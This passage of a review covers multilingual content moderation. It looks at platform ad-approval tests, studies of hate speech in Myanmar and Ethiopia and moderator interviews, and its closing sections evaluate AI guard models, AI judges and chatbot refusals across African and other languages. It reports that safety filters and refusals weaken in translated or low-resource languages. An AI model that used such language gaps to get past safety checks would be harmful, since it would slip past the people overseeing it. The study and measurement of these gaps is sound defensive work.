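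Facebook approved all 70 ads in Burmese, Amharic, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, and 46 of the 50 in English. The gap is in the expected direction, but it is small, and the ads differed from country to country. Facebook approved all eight Burmese ads, but it also approved nine out of ten English death threats against American election workers, on the day of the 2022 midterms and the day before. The Burmese result alone is therefore weak evidence that Facebook moderates Burmese worse than English.

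The South African tests are the fairest comparison because the testers translated the same ads into each language. In June 2023 Facebook rejected one ad in English and Afrikaans but approved it in Xhosa and Zulu. This is what one would expect if language were the obstacle, but it is a single ad, and in December there was no difference between the languages.

Kenya offers another small clue. Facebook at first rejected the English ads for bad grammar and profanity, and invited the testers to revise them. They corrected the grammar, took out the swearing and left in the calls to ethnic violence, and Facebook approved the lot. The Swahili ads went through unedited. Facebook's checks on English could apparently find a swear word and still miss an incitement to kill, while in Swahili there is no sign that they found anything. (The Swahili versions may have contained less to object to.)

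TikTok also approved all 40 ads in the December test, and its explanation shows how little an outsider can infer from the final decision. Global Witness concluded that the platforms' automated systems were not fit for purpose. TikTok replied that its software had correctly flagged the ads but a human moderator had overridden it. It also said that its moderators speak all four languages. If that is true, which only TikTok's records could confirm, the moderator made the error and buying better software would have been the wrong remedy.

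Global Witness thinks the country matters more than the language. Facebook rejected at least some ads in both English and Spanish in the United States, but none in Myanmar, Ethiopia, Kenya or Norway, where the testers submitted a mixture of hate speech and health misinformation. The Facebook results are fairly weak evidence for this view, because most of the ads rejected in the United States contained election misinformation, which the testers did not submit in the other four countries.

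In the autumn of 2022, YouTube caught every test ad containing election misinformation in the United States, in English and Spanish, and approved every one in Brazil, according to a Global Witness review of that year's tests. Portuguese is not an under-resourced language. YouTube could evidently stop such ads when it made the effort, but it seems not to have made the same effort in Brazil.

Results can also change from one round of testing to the next. Facebook approved two of ten Spanish-language election ads in one American test and five of the same ten two days later, when the testers used a different account. In Brazil it approved some ads it had previously rejected.

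### Rejecting an ad for the wrong reason

Platforms have passed some of these tests. Before the 2024 British general election, Global Witness (2024) submitted four election misinformation ads each to TikTok and YouTube, which rejected them all or suspended the accounts. TikTok had clearly improved since 2022, when it approved 90% of the American election ads. But in other tests in 2024, YouTube approved every such ad in India. In Ireland it caught 14 of 16, while TikTok caught none.

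A pass may not require much understanding. TikTok bans all ads that refer to an election, so its software could have rejected the British ads by recognising the subject, without checking whether the claims were true. YouTube bans only the misinformation, so its pass is more impressive.

For Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026), researchers submitted 15 ads in Brazilian Portuguese to Facebook before the October 2026 presidential election. Fourteen contained election disinformation and one was harmless. Facebook approved eight of the 14. It stopped the other six because the account had not completed the identity check that Meta requires for political advertising. It stopped the harmless ad for the same reason, so the test gives no evidence that Facebook detected any of the disinformation. Facebook identified seven ads as political but failed to do so for the other eight, including one that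 called for a military revolution.

Most of the hate speech tests included no harmless ads, so they can measure only under-enforcement. A platform that rejected every ad in Amharic would have received a perfect score.

Other recent results for Facebook have been mixed. It approved 14 of 22 violent and inflammatory ads aimed at Indian voters, according to Ekō's *Meta fails to stop violent and inflammatory AI-generated ads targeting Indian voters* (2024). The ads were in English, Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Kannada, and Facebook rejected five for breaking its Community Standards, according to the full report (Ekō, 2024). Before Germany's 2025 election, Meta approved half of a set of ads attacking Muslims and Jews, and X approved all of them (Ynetnews' *X and Meta approved antisemitic and anti-Muslim content in Germany*). When Global Witness repeated its American election test in October 2024,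 the companies did better than in 2022, and Facebook improved the most (Fortune, 2024). The tested content varies too much to show a trend, but Facebook clearly no longer approves everything.

### 232 posts in Myanmar

Human Rights Myanmar studied real posts instead. Between August 2025 and July 2026, its researchers looked for hate speech on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok, using keyword searches, the platforms' recommendations and tips from other groups. They found 612 posts, 232 of them on Facebook. They watched each Facebook post for a month, reported those that were still up, and appealed whenever Facebook rejected a report. The reports came from ordinary accounts inside Myanmar with no visible link to the organisation, so Facebook presumably treated them like any other user's reports.

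| Stage | Gone at this stage | Still up |
|---|---|---|
| Posts found | – | 232 |
| After a month without intervention | 132 | 100 |
| After reports | 3 | 97 |
| After appeals | 13 | 84 |

A chart in the study gives 140 deletions after the first round of reports, but 232 minus 97 is 135. Facebook rejected 89 of the 100 reports and never answered eight. It then accepted 13 of the 89 appeals, rejected 68 and left eight unanswered. More than a third of the original posts were still up after the appeals.

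The 132 early disappearances are the study's most encouraging result but also the hardest to interpret, because Facebook displays the same notice whether its software, a reviewer, or the post's author removed the post. DVB's *Meta’s moderation shift leaves Myanmar nationalities exposed to online hate* (2026) attributes all 132 to Facebook's automated moderation, but the researchers say they could not determine the cause. The total also misses Facebook's fastest removals, because the researchers would rarely have found a post that software deleted within a minute.

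The figure of three successful reports also needs caution, because the researchers reported only posts that had already stayed up for a month. If Facebook had removed the clearest violations by then, the remaining hundred would have been unusually difficult cases, and Facebook may already have reviewed some of them and decided to keep them. Reports filed on the first day might have succeeded more often.

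Facebook's reviewers may also have disagreed with the researchers about what counts as hate speech. Human Rights Myanmar used the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN framework that weighs six factors: the social context, the speaker's standing, the speaker's intent, the content, its reach and the likelihood of harm. The group argues that posts serious enough to meet this standard would generally break Facebook's rules too. That is plausible for the slurs and mockery that appeared in three quarters of the posts, but less certain for some of the other posts, since Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025. Burmese speakers from outside the group could help settle this by applying Facebook's current rules to the 84 posts that stayed up.

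The study provides little evidence about the worst posts. The researchers immediately reported any particularly dangerous posts they found, all of which incited imminent physical harm, and excluded them from the sample. This was surely right, but it left only two or three posts with such incitement in the sample, about 1%, and all of those stayed up. The ad tests used blatant calls for violence, while this study mostly covers mockery and accusations against whole groups, which take more knowledge of Myanmar to judge.

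### Rejections after exactly 96 hours

Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the researchers submitted them, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. The pattern covers more than 100 submissions. When Facebook accepted a report or an appeal, the decision came at no particular interval.

Human Rights Myanmar raises the possibility that Facebook automatically closes reports when they reach a deadline, to keep its backlog down, without any real assessment by a person or software. The organisation mentions batch processing, queues and internal targets as other possible explanations, and concludes that it can neither establish automatic closure nor rule it out.

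A daily batch job would produce equal waiting times only if the researchers had filed many reports at once, because reports filed at different times would wait different lengths of time for the same run. If they filed the reports at scattered times, a timer that starts with each submission is the more likely explanation. Facebook might still have assessed the reports early and held back its answers until the timer ran out, but it is hard to see why it would do this only with rejections.

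The answer would change what we can conclude about Facebook from the study. The company decided 92 reports and 81 appeals, and accepted 16 of these 173, or 9%. If it assessed all of them, it looked at the posts and almost always disagreed with the researchers, a problem that better Burmese readers might solve. If it closed 100 of them automatically, it assessed only 73 and accepted 22% of those. The main problem would then be that it usually did not look at the posts, and fixing that would take more Burmese readers, or software that can do the job. Meta's logs would show whether anyone opened each report.

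### What a random sample adds

Human Rights Myanmar had no matching set of English posts, so its results can't show that Facebook moderates Burmese worse than English. It also had no harmless Burmese posts to show how many disappear for other reasons. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of comparison for Twitter.

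The researchers started with every public tweet from a single day in September 2022, collected about ten minutes after posting. They drew 30,000 of these at random in each of eight languages, including English, Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Three native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's own rules. This design removes two weaknesses of the Myanmar study, because the researchers neither chose the posts nor applied a standard of their own. But even with training and a shared rulebook, the labellers agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful, offensive or neither.

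Tonneau and colleagues found 706 hateful tweets. Five months later, 144 of them (20.4%) were gone, but other tweets had disappeared almost as often. After adjusting for differences between the tweets, the researchers estimated the gap at 2.6 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. Most of the hateful tweets that disappeared would probably have disappeared anyway, because users deleted them or Twitter suspended the accounts for something else.

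Some of the 132 posts in Myanmar must also have disappeared for reasons other than their content. But a loss of 57% in one month is far more than 20% in five months, so Facebook probably removed many of them because of their content. The comparison is rough because the platforms, years and methods of finding posts all differed.

Twitter's removal rates did not differ significantly by language. About 26% of hateful tweets in English were gone, against 22% in Arabic and 9% in Portuguese, but the Portuguese figure is three tweets out of 32, and a large gap could go undetected in samples this small. The researchers also compared English tweets from four countries, which bears on whether platforms favour some countries. The removal rate was highest for India (19%), followed by the United States (15%), Kenya (10%) and Nigeria (8%), but these differences were at most marginally significant.

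The best-designed outside test found that Twitter neglected hate speech about equally in every language tested. But the test covered only widely used languages that already had a published collection of labelled hate speech, and it did not include Burmese or Amharic.

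## Moderator counts, interviews and annotation studies

Outside tests can show that a platform left up a threat, but they rarely show whether anyone who knew the language had looked at it. Staffing figures and interviews help answer that question. Researchers have also asked fluent speakers to label posts, which shows how much a platform could gain by hiring people who know the language.

### What platforms disclose about their readers

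For each official EU language, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish how many people moderate content, what linguistic expertise they have, and how accurate the platform's automated systems are. The requirement covers Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not Burmese or Amharic, which have tens of millions each, because neither of those two is an official EU language. *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* (Ali, 2026) recommends that governments elsewhere require similar reports.

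Such counts may include a moderator who works in three languages three times, and a total for Arabic would not show how many moderators understand Libyan Arabic. But a published count would at least have settled how many moderators Facebook had for Ethiopia in 2021.

Much of what is known about moderation in African languages comes from former moderators. Gebrekidan (2024), who started moderating Facebook posts in Nairobi in March 2021, reports that 260 moderators lost their jobs after Meta ended its contract with their employer, Samasource, in January 2023.

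TikTok also moderates African content from Kenya. It told the Christian Science Monitor that it uses software and human moderators in many languages, but declined to say which African languages its AI tools cover, according to Chamisa (2026), in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*. Chamisa, who runs a company that builds moderation software for African languages, cites a 2025 review in which only 42 African languages had any meaningful presence in the major language models. The models handled just four of them consistently: Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy. The review covered general-purpose models, so it doesn't show what TikTok's moderation tools can read. (It also doesn't match the number in Chamisa's title.)

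TikTok publishes video removal totals by country. It removed more than 450,000 videos from Kenya in the first quarter of 2025 and 592,000 in the second, and attributes most removals to automated systems. Kenyans post in English, Swahili, Luo, Kikuyu and many other languages. Without a breakdown by language, nobody outside TikTok can tell whether its software was removing videos in all of these or mainly in the ones it could process.

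Chala (2026), in *From Detection to Counterspeech*, looked for what Facebook, X and TikTok publish about moderation in Amharic and Afan Oromo, and found that they published nothing about either language. Chala explains that even the companies may overlook moderation failures, because software that cannot process a language often reports zero detections instead of an error. In a company's totals, that language looks the same as one with no hate speech.

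### Judging a video by its complaints

Bereket Tsegay, who speaks Amharic, worked as a moderator at TikTok's Kenyan hub. Chamisa recounts that his queue included videos in Luo, Kikuyu, Dinka and dozens of other languages he did not know. He usually left such a video up if nothing looked wrong on screen and nobody had reported it, but he took it down if many people had reported it.

Judging posts by the number of complaints was a reasonable way to do an impossible job, but it is easy to exploit. Elswah and colleagues found that speakers of Maghrebi Arabic and Swahili organise mass reporting, sometimes to remove harmful posts that a platform ignored and sometimes to silence people. Chala describes rival political groups in Ethiopia doing the same. A moderator who relies on complaint counts will remove a harmless video if enough people report it, and will leave up a threat if the people who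 see it approve of it.

Tsegay at least knew that he did not understand the videos. In the Tamil part of their study, Elswah and colleagues spoke to moderators who had been hired because they knew English and who reviewed posts that software had translated into English. These moderators were not told the original language. A fluent mistranslation, like the Burmese one about a rainbow, would have given them no reason to ask a Tamil speaker.

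The translation problem in Quechua affected both the posts and the rules. A representative of one social media company said the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review, which surprised many of the linguists and software developers in the study. The rules had been translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Former moderators said some harmful Quechua posts stayed up because the words had no Spanish equivalent, so no rule clearly covered them. One major company had not hired moderators who spoke indigenous languages until a few years before the study, and the researchers could not establish who had handled Quechua posts before then.

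Even moderators who knew the language were often given posts in an unfamiliar dialect. Contractors in East Africa mostly hired people from the country where they had an office, partly to avoid visas, so Kenyans moderated most Swahili content and few Tanzanians took part. Tunisians reviewed posts from the Gulf, and Facebook's contractors in Casablanca also had mismatched dialects. Shahid and colleagues interviewed AI specialists rather than moderators, so their account of Kenyans receiving unfamiliar Swahili dialects is secondhand, but it agrees with what moderators told Elswah and colleagues. The two studies are not fully independent, since Elswah worked on both.

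The moderators in Elswah and colleagues' study had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves 29 to 41 seconds per item in an eight-hour shift without breaks. Training usually lasted two weeks and relied on Western examples, including American celebrities' pages. Moderators described the two final tests, on the rules and on dialect, as easy to pass.

These interviews cannot show how often moderators receive posts they can't read, because people with complaints may be more willing to talk and confidentiality agreements keep others quiet. But moderators were assigned such posts in several regions and at more than one company, so it was not a single office's mistake.

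### One set of rules or many

Companies also disagree about how much their rules should vary from place to place. Elswah and colleagues found that Meta, X and YouTube apply nearly the same rules everywhere, apart from temporary changes during elections and crises. Company representatives said this treats users equally and makes it harder for governments to demand special rules against their critics. A single set of rules is also easier for moderators to learn.

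Platform rules may omit local forms of abuse. Tamil users complained that platforms left up caste-based harassment because their American rules did not list caste as a protected characteristic. Even a moderator who fully understood such a post could have had no rule to apply to it.

TikTok adapts some of its rules to local customs. It divided the Middle East and North Africa into three zones, two of which it later merged. A video of a woman in short sleeves could stay up if it came from Tunisia but not from a Gulf country. Kenyan users could post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but moderators had to remove such posts from Tanzania. Moderators told the researchers that they often forgot which interpretation applied where. Local rules can also turn a majority's prejudices into policy, particularly against LGBTQ people.

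JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform with about three million users, has moderators review content from their own countries and uses little automation. Elswah and colleagues report that its users are largely satisfied, but give no error rate. It is also unclear whether a company with a thousand times as many users could moderate this way.

Their survey suggests large differences between languages. About 58% of the Tamil respondents said that a platform had removed or restricted something of theirs, compared with 42% for Quechua, 41% for Maghrebi Arabic and 22% for Swahili. The low Swahili figure can't be credited to any company's approach, because the respondents were frequent users who posted about different subjects on different platforms, and many of the Arabic speakers had been posting about the war in Gaza.

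### Seven experts read 340 posts

In 2025, Ali and colleagues at the Distributed AI Research Institute and several universities published *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content*. It examines what else moderators would need if a company solved all these staffing problems and gave every post to someone who knew the language.

*What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) describes a study in which researchers used keyword searches to collect 5.5 million posts about the Tigray war from X, then called Twitter, and wrote a rulebook based on the platform's own policies. They recruited seven experts on the war, including journalists, activists and a former moderator, who between them spoke Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English. Over four months the experts labelled 340 of the posts, in weekly batches of 55 that were meant to take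 no more than an hour. They also met to discuss the posts they disagreed on.

The annotators disagreed 71% of the time at first and 40% of the time after five meetings. They discussed one batch before labelling the next, so they may have been learning from each other and disagreeing less often about new posts.

The meaning of a 71% disagreement rate depends on how many people label each post. Suppose all seven experts labelled every post and one dissenter counted as disagreement. If each expert independently chose the usual answer 84% of the time, all seven would choose it for only about 30% of posts (0.84 to the seventh power), and they would disagree about most of the rest. Any two of them would still agree at least 70% of the time, so the 71% rate is compatible with seven fairly consistent experts.

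The reasons for their disagreements are more informative than the rate. One post contained the word "Woyane", which means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya. allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War* quotes the researchers' explanation that Eritreans, but not Tigrayans, use the word for the TPLF, Tigray's ruling party. During the war, the Ethiopian government and its allies often used the Amharic equivalent to imply that all Tigrayans belonged to the party.

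Whether a post stays up can depend on whether the moderator takes "Woyane" to mean a political party or Tigrayans in general, because platforms may protect an ethnic group from attacks that they allow against a party. An Eritrean moderator who is fluent in the language could understand the word as Eritreans normally do, and leave up a post that a Tigrayan would recognise as a call for violence against Tigrayans in general. The experts learned about these meanings only when they discussed why their labels differed.

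Local experience did not always help either. One Amharic post said, in translation, "Clean the cockroaches." To recognise it as a call to kill people, a reader had to know that the government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans cockroaches. An expert who had been in Tigray during the wartime communications blackout missed the meaning, while one who lived abroad and had been archiving hateful posts recognised it quickly. In Myanmar, activists worried that reviewers from the diaspora had lost touch with the country, but in this case the expert abroad had seen more of what people were posting.

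The researchers compared the labels the group reached through discussion with those a majority vote would have produced, and 51% differed. If that is a share of all 340 posts, and discussion didn't change any unanimous labels, it overturned the majority in roughly seven out of ten disputed cases. Sometimes one expert persuaded all the others.

This doesn't prove that the labels reached through discussion were better. The study had no independent answer key, and a group can defer to its most confident member instead of its best-informed one. But in cases like the cockroach post, a majority vote would have discarded a relevant fact that only the minority knew.

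### How the moderators settled disagreements

Ali and colleagues also interviewed 15 moderators who had worked on African content for a contractor they call OutModeration. The contractor tested applicants' cultural knowledge by asking about public figures and political events, which anyone could look up. Because it was short of staff, moderators often worked in languages or dialects they did not know.

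When moderators disagreed, OutModeration took a majority vote. According to Iyer, this meant that the larger ethnic group on the team consistently won, whether or not it was right. In a war between ethnic groups, that can let the side that benefits from a post keep it up. The contractor also penalised moderators whose accuracy scores were too low. One quality analyst told the researchers, "We turn [moderators] into robots". If the contractor counted a label as accurate when it matched the majority's, a moderator who was the only one to recognise a coded threat would have lost marks for a correct label.

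An overseer who could not read the posts would probably misinterpret the results. Once moderators learned not to object, disagreement would fall and accuracy scores would rise, even if the decisions had become worse.

### Agreement on easier questions

Fluent readers sometimes agree much more closely. For Chala's study, two people labelled Amharic and Afan Oromo posts as hate speech, counterspeech (replies that challenge hate speech) or neutral. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.971. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so it is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If chance alone would produce 55% agreement, a kappa of 0.971 means they agreed about 98.7% of the time.

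Chala's two coders had an easier task than Ali's seven experts. They chose among three broad labels, and the kappa figure excludes posts that either coder considered misinformation. Chala also selected the posts deliberately rather than at random. Of the 838 posts in the final set, 597 were hate speech, and many of these may have been blatant. Ali's experts had to apply a more detailed rulebook to posts found by keyword search.

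Fluent reviewers can misapply detailed rules even when a post contains no slang. In another Ethiopian case, two Amharic-speaking reviewers left up a post that urged the national army to turn its guns on the "Abiy Ahmed group", meaning the prime minister's side, and warned government forces that they would die if they did not surrender. The Oversight Board reports that a temporary team of experts Meta had set up for Ethiopia found that the post violated Meta's rules on incitement. The first two reviewers probably understood the words but were unsure how the rule applied to one army threatening another.

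### Is the gap a choice about spending?

Many of the specialists whom Shahid and colleagues interviewed think companies know how to moderate Swahili or Quechua better but don't consider those markets worth the expense. One specialist who had worked at Meta said that its safety staff put the United States first because the company made most of its revenue in Western markets. Shahid and colleagues also cite a figure, published in 2021, that Meta spent 87% of its global budget for fighting misinformation on the United States, which had about 10% of its users. That would be about 60 times as much per user as it spent in the rest of the world, though the figure covers only misinformation.

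The companies' behaviour in smaller markets is consistent with this. An American policy manager told Elswah and colleagues that their company considered adapting enforcement to a language only during a crisis or under government pressure. A Quechua linguist told Shahid and colleagues that when their group approached Google about building Quechua resources, Google proposed that they work as volunteers. Facebook also failed to hire Burmese reviewers it could easily have afforded.

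Others see a hard technical problem, because languages vary by region, users mix them, and hateful slang keeps changing. A Tanzanian professor told Shahid and colleagues that people spread hatred around Kenya's 2007 election with the word "madoadoa", which means "spots". By the 2022 election they had switched to phrases from a popular song, so a classifier trained on posts from the first election would have been little use.

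Scarce data makes this worse. Chala tested three classifiers on the same 838 posts. Perspective, Google's widely used tool for scoring abusive text, did not support Amharic or Afan Oromo, and it caught only about a tenth of the hate speech in human translations into English. Software adapted to African languages did far better on Amharic but failed badly on Afan Oromo, which has more native speakers than any other language in Ethiopia. That software's training data, a collection called AfriHate, included Oromo, so having some data was evidently not enough.

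Companies hoped to avoid building a separate system for each language. According to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, Facebook promoted a model in 2019 that could learn a task in one language and apply it in others with no further training data. In 2021 it announced another system that it said worked in more than 100 languages. Some of Shahid and colleagues' interviewees thought this approach was a mistake, because a model with limited capacity can get worse at each language as developers add more. The Quechua linguist had got much better results by splitting words according to Quechua grammar. Limited capacity may be less of a problem for today's much larger models, but companies have published little about how well they moderate particular languages.

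The shortage of data is partly the result of earlier spending decisions. *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) introduced a large set of labelled Tigrinya posts more than two years after the war in Tigray ended. Researchers built it because so little data was available for the language, which has about 10 million speakers. Facebook already had Tigrinya posts and could have paid speakers to label them before the war.

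Platforms can also pay for some of the expertise that Ali and colleagues recommend, but it is expensive. If all seven experts spent an hour on each batch of 55 posts, and each of the five meetings lasted an hour, the group spent about 78 person-hours on 340 posts, or nearly 14 minutes per post. That is 20 to 30 times as long as a commercial moderator gets. No platform could do this for everything users report, but one could do it for a few hundred disputed posts a month and use the results to update its rules and teach other moderators what terms like "cockroaches" currently mean.

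Moderation also fails in English, which is the strongest evidence that lack of money is not the only cause and that a company with enough moderators may still not use them well. Facebook has spent far more on moderating English than Amharic, yet it approved nearly all the English ads in Global Witness's tests. Twitter did little better in English than in the other languages that Tonneau and colleagues studied.

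Too little spending seems to explain most of the failures in Myanmar and Ethiopia, where an ordinary fluent reader could have recognised the most notorious posts as harmful. Difficulties with dialect and context matter more once a company has fluent readers.

It is still unclear how many harmful posts are as obvious as these. A company could find out by drawing a random sample of Amharic posts and having ordinary Amharic-speaking moderators judge them at their usual speed. A panel like Ali's would then discuss the same posts without seeing the moderators' decisions. If the moderators caught 80 of every 100 posts that the panel considered harmful, hiring more of them would solve most of the problem. If they caught only 30, the company would need to find people with much rarer knowledge and give them time to discuss the posts.

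## Controlled tests of AI safety filters and AI judges across languages

If companies will not hire enough people who read Amharic or Burmese, AI systems might review content in those languages instead. Today's large language models handle far more languages than the classifiers Facebook had in 2021, and Meta is already using them for more of its enforcement. AI developers also use such models to check other models. A guard model screens users' requests to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers, and flags anything that breaks a policy. An AI judge grades other models' answers, often thousands of them, with little or no human review.

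Researchers can run more controlled tests on AI safety filters and AI judges than on Facebook. They can give a model the same item in several languages, include harmless items as well as harmful ones, and compare each verdict with a known answer. Few of the advertisement tests did all of this.

### Fifteen models and ten African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guard models and seven general-purpose models. It started from questions that 155 doctors, teachers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries had written for a Google project to probe AI systems. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules suited to the country. Two other models then wrote conversations between a user and an assistant, one in which the assistant followed the policy and one in which it broke a rule. Google Translate translated the policies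 and conversations into African languages.

Each model had to decide whether the assistant had broken the policy. In the first condition, everything was in English. In the second, the conversation was in an African language and the policy stayed in English. In the third, both were in the African language.

The researchers scored the models by F1, the measure Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used for language identification tools. F1 equals 2pr/(p + r), multiplied here by 100, where r (recall) is the share of violations a model catches and p (precision) is the share of its flags that are correct. Very different filters can get the same F1. In a set of 200 conversations, half of which break a policy, a filter that catches 60 violations and wrongly flags 20 other conversations has a recall of 60%, a precision of 75% and an F1 of 67. A filter that flags all 200 has a recall of 100%, a precision of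 50% and the same F1. About half the conversations in this benchmark break their policy, so a filter could score roughly 67 by flagging everything.

| Model | All English | Policy in English, conversation translated | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
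| NeMoGuard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.3 70B (general-purpose) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general-purpose) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Fourteen of the 15 models scored lower with everything translated than with everything in English. The score of gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, an OpenAI guard model with 20 billion parameters, fell from 97 to 78. If it missed violations and raised false alarms at equal rates, each rate rose from about three per hundred to about 22. An overseer who had tested it only in English would have expected far fewer errors.

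The larger, 120-billion-parameter version of the same guard model did worse, scoring 52. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that intensive safety training had tied it too closely to English patterns. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 120-billion-parameter model without this extra training scored 65, also well below the 75 scored by its smaller version.

PolyGuard was the only model whose score did not fall in the African languages, but this doesn't show that it handles them well. Its score of 61 is lower than it would have got by flagging every conversation, and it missed more violations in English than in the African languages. PolyGuard applies its own fixed list of harms, but the task was to apply a policy written for a specific setting, such as health advice in Nigeria. It can therefore miss a violation because its list doesn't cover it, just as a moderator can understand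 a Tamil post about caste but have no rule to apply to it.

Eleven of the 15 models did better when the policy stayed in English. A company can easily keep its rules in English, so the middle column is probably a fairer guide to how these models would perform on a real platform. Google Translate may also have caused some of the further drop, because a model can't enforce a rule that was garbled in translation. An automatic check gave the translated conversations average scores above 90% in all ten languages, but the translated policies scored much lower in several, including 43% in Igbo. The researchers discarded only the worst translations.

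The averages also hide large differences between languages. With everything translated, a selection of the models misjudged 24% of the Swahili conversations and 32% of the Zulu ones, but 42% of those in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. Guessing would give about 50%. (The Nyanja figure rests on only 39 test items.)

### What native speakers added

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (October 2026) relied much more on people in *AFRIGUARD*, which covers ten African languages, including Amharic, Oromo, Hausa and Wolof. An AI model wrote requests that a user might make to a chatbot, half of them harmless, and software translated them. Three paid native speakers per language labelled every request as safe or unsafe, and reviewers corrected translations that had changed the meaning or sounded unnatural.

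Nearly half of the specialised filters, known as guard models, had an F1 score of 53 or less on the African-language requests. This version of F1 averages the results for safe and unsafe requests, so guessing would score about 50. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while the other guard models more often flagged harmless ones, so a company's choice of filter would affect which error it made more often. Meta made the first error in Hebrew and the second in Arabic in May 2021.

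General-purpose models did better, and the best current ones did very well. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge, graded how safely ten models responded to the requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 in the African languages and 98.8 in English. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.7 and 87.8, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 32.2 and 76.0. AI judges are known to favour output like their own, and Sol is closely related to Luna, so Luna's lead over Gemini may be somewhat too large. That bias would not explain why Luna did nearly as well in Hausa or Amharic as in English.

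The best models can therefore probably do much of the reading that Facebook's staff could not do in Amharic and Oromo in 2020. However, the tests used chatbot requests in fairly standard language. Social media posts would be harder because they often mix languages or use coded terms such as "cockroaches".

Models also had trouble identifying the kind of harm. None reached an F1 of 60 when sorting requests into ten categories, though many requests fit several categories and careful people might disagree about which to choose. A platform that ranks its queue by severity needs to identify the kind of harm as well as detect it.

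Azime and colleagues then trained their own filter on an enlarged version of their data. It has 270 million parameters and performs competitively with models up to 30 times its size. A filter this small takes little compute to run, which makes it harder to defend leaving Hausa or Wolof without one.

### Models that were less safe in English

Chatbots also moderate themselves by refusing harmful requests. According to the systematic review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), most studies find that they do this less reliably in smaller languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) reported a more complicated pattern.

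The researchers put 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages, to 61 model configurations. Each configuration was a model with a particular setting for how random its answers are. Every configuration answered each request ten times in each language, which produced 1.9 million responses, and GPT-5.2 graded them. Twenty-two configurations gave unsafe answers more often in English than in any other language tested, including Swahili, Javanese and Bengali.

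The figure of 22 makes the reversal look more widespread than it was, because the 61 configurations came from only 16 models. When the researchers counted each model once, six were least safe in English. All 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations showed the reversal. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. Most of the models were small, cheap ones that newer versions have since replaced.

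On a second set of requests, the number of configurations that were least safe in English was again 22, this time out of 53. But eight Grok configurations had dropped out of the group and eight GPT ones had joined it, so the pattern depends on the requests as well as the model. The researchers don't know the cause, but they raise the possibility that companies may balance helpfulness and safety differently.

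### The formula term by term

A failure rate doesn't distinguish a careless model from a difficult language or a badly translated request. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, which testing organisations use to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. Here the models are the students, and "ability" means giving safe answers:

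P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| β | How hard this request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | How much harder the language makes all requests, for all models |
| τ | How much harder this particular request is in this language, beyond γ |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

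The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and larger numbers come closer to 100%. For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero, so their values for other languages are relative to English.

If α is 1, a model has a θ of 2 and a request has a β of 0, the chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. If the model is a little weaker in Swahili (δ = −0.5) and the language is a little harder (γ = 0.3), the total falls to 1.2 and the chance to 77%. If this request also has a τ of 2, the total falls to −0.8 and the chance to 31%. A developer who saw the 31% might want to retrain the whole model in Swahili, even though most of the drop comes from this one request.

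One request with a very high τ was about hot-wiring a car, but the Bengali version asked how to warm one up. The AI judge marked only 43% of answers to the Bengali version as safe, so the mistranslation probably made the models look more dangerous in Bengali than they were. Across all requests, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but severe mistranslations were common among the most extreme cases.

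The split between γ, the effect of a language on all requests, and τ, its additional effect on a single request, depends partly on assumptions. If every request were harder in Swahili, the formula would fit the data equally well whether the difficulty was assigned to γ or to the τ of each request. The researchers therefore used 40 requests that behaved similarly across languages as fixed points, and assumed that most values of τ are close to zero. Both choices are reasonable, but a native speaker should read the request before anyone repairs a model on the basis of one τ.

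### Answers that are safe by accident

The formula has no term for whether the model understood the request. If a model cannot read Javanese and gives a vague reply, the reply may count as safe because it does no harm. The model then looks more cautious in Javanese than in English, even though it only failed to understand the conversation.

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) sorted GPT-4's answers to harmful requests into harmful, harmless and irrelevant, and calculated the harmful share only among the relevant ones. In Hausa, 76% of the answers were relevant, and 32% of those were harmful. Counting irrelevant answers as safe would have lowered the harmful share to 24%, making GPT-4 look safer because it understood fewer of the requests.

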